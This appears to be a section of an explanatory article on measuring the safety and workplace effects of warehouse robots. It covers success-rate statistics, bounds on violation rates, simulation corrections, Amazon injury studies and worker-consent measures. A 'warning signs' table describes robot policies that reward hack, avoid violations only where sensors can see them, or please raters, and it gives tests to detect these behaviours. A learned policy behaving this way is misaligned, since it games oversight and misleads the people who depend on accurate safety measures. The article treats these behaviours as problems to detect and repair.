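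A robot can also cause harm in attempts that count as successful. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which collisions didn't end the attempt, so a robot arm could reach its goal through a pillar. The success rate stayed near 100% even for a policy that collided in 80% of attempts. The rate of success without a collision, about 20% for that policy, is more useful.

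*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports collision-free success separately from overall success, along with the robot's speed when it first touches an obstacle. Speed matters because a robot that hits something at 1.5 metres per second has about 56 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.2.

### How certain a success rate is

The best phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts (98.3%). The 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are consistent with this result, is about 94% to 99.8%.

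If the tote robot had the same result, it would fail about twice an hour when handling 120 totes an hour, though the interval runs from one failure every four hours to seven an hour. If each failure takes two minutes to clean up, a dozen robots would create 48 minutes of work every hour at the best estimate, which one person can do. At the top of the interval, they would create 168 minutes of work every hour, enough to need three people.

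Small tests give much less certain results than large ones. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. For a success rate near 50%, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way after ten attempts and about ten points after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real attempts to estimate each success rate.

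Comparing two policies takes more attempts than testing one. *Physical AI* calculates that engineers need about 356 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. The same kind of calculation gives about 2,300 attempts with each policy for rates of 98% and 99%. That would be impractical for most laboratories, but one tote robot makes 2,300 deliveries in 19 hours.

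These figures assume that attempts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that they may not be if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. For example, ten failures in a row caused by one loose wheel are evidence of a single fault. It helps to spread the test over several robots and days, and to check how much the results vary between them.

A team that looks at the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will often find one by chance. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares policies in 10 to 50 attempts and needs up to 32% fewer attempts than equally accurate methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measures other than success or failure. For the tote robot, these could include delivery time or distance from people.

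### Showing that a violation is rare

A violation might be the tote robot driving towards a person at full speed. If violations happen independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a violation:

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

To show that violations happen less than once in 1,000 robot-hours, the company needs about 3,000 robot-hours without one. A dozen robots working 16 hours a day take about 16 days to reach that total. If one violation occurs, the company needs about 4,700 robot-hours in total.

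Retraining restarts the count, because the old hours describe a different policy. Robots that get a new policy every week collect 1,344 hours before the next change, at best enough to show a rate below one in 450 hours. A company that wants stronger evidence has to retrain less often. It can also keep the separate safety devices unchanged, so that the evidence about them carries over.

The company learns little from the hours a robot spends in an empty aisle. If people are nearby only a tenth of the time, 3,000 robot-hours contain 300 hours in which a violation could have happened. Poor sensors also weaken the evidence. If they miss half of all violations at random, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

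### What near misses and simulation can add

Near misses are far more common than injuries, so a change shows up in them sooner. If the weekly number falls from 40 to 20 under similar conditions, the company can be fairly confident after two weeks that the robots are behaving differently. It can't conclude that injuries will also halve, because the new policy may avoid harmless close passes but not the dangerous ones at blind corners. Near-miss counts also don't cover strain injuries, such as a shoulder hurt by packing too fast.

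Simulation can reduce the number of real attempts a test needs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreate each real attempt in a simulator and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose the tote robot makes 100 deliveries and succeeds in 85, while the simulated copies succeed in 91. The correction is −6 points, so if 2,000 further simulations succeed 92% of the time, the estimate for the real robot is 86%.

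This helps only if the simulator predicts individual attempts well. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that the differences between real and simulated results must vary less than the real results do. If the real and simulated outcomes disagree in 10 of the 100 pairs, the variance is 0.096 for the differences and 0.128 for the real results, so the company needs about a quarter fewer real attempts. If they disagree in 20 pairs, the variance of the differences is 0.196, and the real attempts alone give a better estimate. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real attempts in their experiments, but they also describe a case where the simulation differed too much from reality to help.

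Simulation can also help with dangers too rare to wait for. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that tracks people with cameras. Its researchers replay each tracking fault in simulation, with the person at random positions around the robot, to see how often it leads to contact:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance of a fault × chance that a fault leads to contact

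With ten checks a second, a fault in one check per million, and contact after 1% of faults, the expected rate is 0.00036 dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 2,800 hours. Testing for a fault rate that low takes three million checks, or about 83 hours of recording. Showing the same contact rate directly would take more than 8,000 hours beside people without any contact.

Consecutive camera images are very similar, so three million of them provide less evidence than three million independent checks. Testing random positions also underestimates the failure rate if the cameras fail mostly when someone is crouching close to the robot. Simulated people behave only as somebody programmed them to, so simulation can't show how real packers will react to a faster robot.

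### Warning signs

Some problems become visible only when the company compares two measures:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training score rises but audited success doesn't | Reward hacking | People label a random sample and the highest-scoring attempts without seeing the scores | Retrain the reward model with the mislabelled attempts, then retrain the robot from an earlier policy |
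| Output rises along with people's workload | The robot leaves hard jobs to people or makes them work faster | Compare each person's pace, heavy lifting and clean-up time under the old and new policies | Subtract people's time from the reward and cap the robot's pace |
| Violations fall only where sensors work well | The robot has learned where it gets penalised | Put temporary cameras in randomly chosen places | Add permanent sensors before retraining |
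| Ratings rise but complaints don't fall | The robot looks good to its raters, or the raters aren't the people it bothers | Ask the people in its path for blind ratings, and measure its distance from them | Change who rates the robot, and wait for the consequences before rating |

The third sign is easy to miss because the recorded total falls so sharply. Suppose the robot commits ten violations near the packing station, where sensors catch 90% as in the earlier example, and ten behind the racks, where they catch 10%. On average, the sensors record 10 of the 20. After training, the robot commits two violations near the station and still ten behind the racks. The sensors now record 2.8 on average, a fall of 72%, while the true number has fallen by only 40%.

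Complaints may rise because people find it easier to report problems, even if the robots behave no worse. The company can check by comparing complaints with a measure that doesn't depend on reporting, such as how often people have to step aside for a robot.

### Injuries and pace in robotic warehouses

Most of the evidence on people who work beside warehouse robots comes from Amazon. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared injuries at its robotic and conventional warehouses, using annual records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, which cause people to miss work. But they had 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion injuries that often lead to lighter duties.

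Suppose a conventional warehouse has 40 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year. A robotic one would then have 24 severe and 71 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 80 to 95. A company that counted only injuries that cause missed work would report a 40% improvement. The total would fall only if severe injuries were almost twice as common as non-severe ones to begin with.

Burtch and colleagues found that a faster pace explains at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), the increase was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times those at conventional sites. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed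 Over One Million Robots* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified these posts.

The study doesn't prove that robots caused the injuries, because robotic warehouses may differ from the others in age, size or goods. Many of Amazon's robots also work in restricted areas, unlike the tote robot. Still, a robot can make people work faster without sharing an aisle with them, by bringing them items faster.

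Earlier investigations seem to contradict the finding on severe injuries. TechHQ's *Are industrial robots safe alongside humans?* (2020) reports that the Center for Investigative Reporting analyzed internal Amazon records and found 50% more serious injuries at sites with robots. But that analysis counted any injury that led to days off or job restrictions as serious, which would include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. At one warehouse, pickers said their expected rate had risen from 100 to 400 items an hour. Amazon replied that its injury numbers were high because it encouraged people to report even minor incidents.

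Amazon disputes that robots make its warehouses more dangerous. In 2023, it said that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries in 2022 than its other sites. This conflicts with the study's finding that total injuries rose, but Amazon's figures cover a later year than the study, and a simple comparison of sites doesn't account for other differences between them.

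The company's overall figures also depend on which injuries it counts. Between 2019 and 2022, Amazon reduced its US rate of lost-time injuries by 69% but its rate of all recordable injuries by only 23%. If a third of recordable injuries had caused lost time in 2019, the rate of the others wouldn't have changed. IBTimes UK reports that the company's worldwide lost-time rate fell by 70% and its recordable rate by 43% between 2019 and 2025. Neither figure separates robotic sites from the rest.

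Critics point out that Amazon's injury rates are still high. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, gives a rate of 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. These figures cover injuries from all causes, so they aren't evidence about robots.

Two internal Amazon studies from 2020 and 2021 also looked at pace, according to Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*. One found a link between speed and injuries. The other estimated how many repetitive movements a worker could make before the risk became substantial, and found that the quotas exceeded that number. Both studies recommended a slower pace, but executives rejected the idea. Amazon said the documents were out of date and its working conditions had improved.

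Together, these sources make a good case for testing how robots affect people's work pace, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many injuries a particular robot would cause or prevent.

### Effects to test even if they are not in the reward

A short trial can't measure injuries directly. Suppose 40 people work beside the tote robots for four weeks. At 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, the company should expect 0.18 injuries in that time. Even if the robots doubled the rate, there would be a 70% chance of seeing none. The trial therefore has to measure conditions that can lead to injuries:

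| Effect | What to measure for each person |
|---|---|
| Pace | Items handled per hour, on average and in the busiest hour |
| Repetition | Repeated movements per hour and different tasks per shift |
| Heavy work | Number and weight of heavy totes |
| Recovery | Late or missed breaks |
| Discomfort | Pain and tiredness at the end of the shift, reported anonymously |
| Minor injuries | First-aid visits and requests for lighter work |

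Measures of effects on co-workers, such as missed breaks, can stay out of the reward because the robot's policy has little influence over some of them. A manager may have decided that a worker should skip a break, for example. Keeping these measures separate also means the robot hasn't learned to manipulate them, so the company can use them as evidence.

The trial should include a peak period. During the Senate HELP Committee's investigation of Amazon, a worker said his delivery station had to handle 120,000 packages at peak instead of the usual 60,000. A robot that sets a comfortable pace in a quiet month may not do so at peak.

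Official injury records alone aren't enough for these measures. NELP's *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023) reports that US safety inspectors found unrecorded injuries at an Amazon warehouse in New York State. Recording them would have raised the site's injury rate by about 50% over a full year. A company should compare its records with first-aid visits and anonymous surveys.

If the test shows that people have to work too fast, the company can calculate the robot's delivery target from a safe pace. Suppose packers and a safety specialist agree on a maximum of 800 items an hour for each packer, and each tote holds eight items. One packer can then take 100 totes an hour. A robot that delivers 120 an hour will overload the packer, so the company should cap its target at 100 or add staff at the station.

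### Dividing the work fairly

A fairness measure can look fine while the robot makes one person's job much harder. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla lift these numbers of heavy totes per shift:

| | Before the new policy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | 30 | 15 |
| Carla | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 90 | 70 |
| Difference between most and fewest | 20 | 20 |

The total has fallen and the difference is the same, so the policy passes both fairness checks suggested earlier, but Carla now lifts 75% more than before. The company should also compare each person's workload with their previous workload, and ask whether those whose workload has risen have agreed to it. If Carla works at the only rack the robot can't reach, rotating people between stations would help more than retraining the robot.

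A fair division also has to include work that nobody counts. In Arbetet's *Stora risker när AI styr på lagret* (2026), Ruben Lind of Sweden's Karolinska Institute describes warehouses where software gives people instructions and measures their pace. Workers earn no points for helping a colleague or for picking up packaging from the floor, which may prevent an accident, and they see this as unfair. If tote robots lead to more litter or more questions from new staff, measuring output per person will make the workers who deal with them look slow.

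Lind and his colleagues found that stress, headaches, body pain and the risk of accidents all increase with the degree of software control. This is another reason to be careful with the test itself, because a manager could use a robot's logs of how long it waited for each picker to rank pickers by how much they delay it. Pickers would then hurry out of the robot's way, which would lower the measured waiting time and make the robot look more considerate.

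### Giving workers a say in the measures

According to Lind, the harmful effects seem to be fewer where unions are strong and take part in planning before the company buys the system. Union involvement may not be the only reason, since these workplaces may also be better in other ways. But involving unions early makes sense, because workers know which problems to look for and the company can still change its plans.

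Lind recommends a risk assessment, a written agreement on what the system may be used for, and checks that the company follows it. For the tote robot, an agreement could give workers these rights:

- They help choose the measures and limits before training starts, and any later change needs their consent.
- They see the results for their own area, including those that reflect badly on the robot.
- Their representatives can pause the trial if it exceeds a limit.
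- Managers may not use the robots' logs to rate or discipline individual workers.

Workers' representatives may not speak for everyone. Temporary staff often have no union, and people in Carla's position may be outnumbered, so both groups should be able to object to a limit that the majority accepts. The company has to respond to objections during the trial, while it can still retrain the policy.
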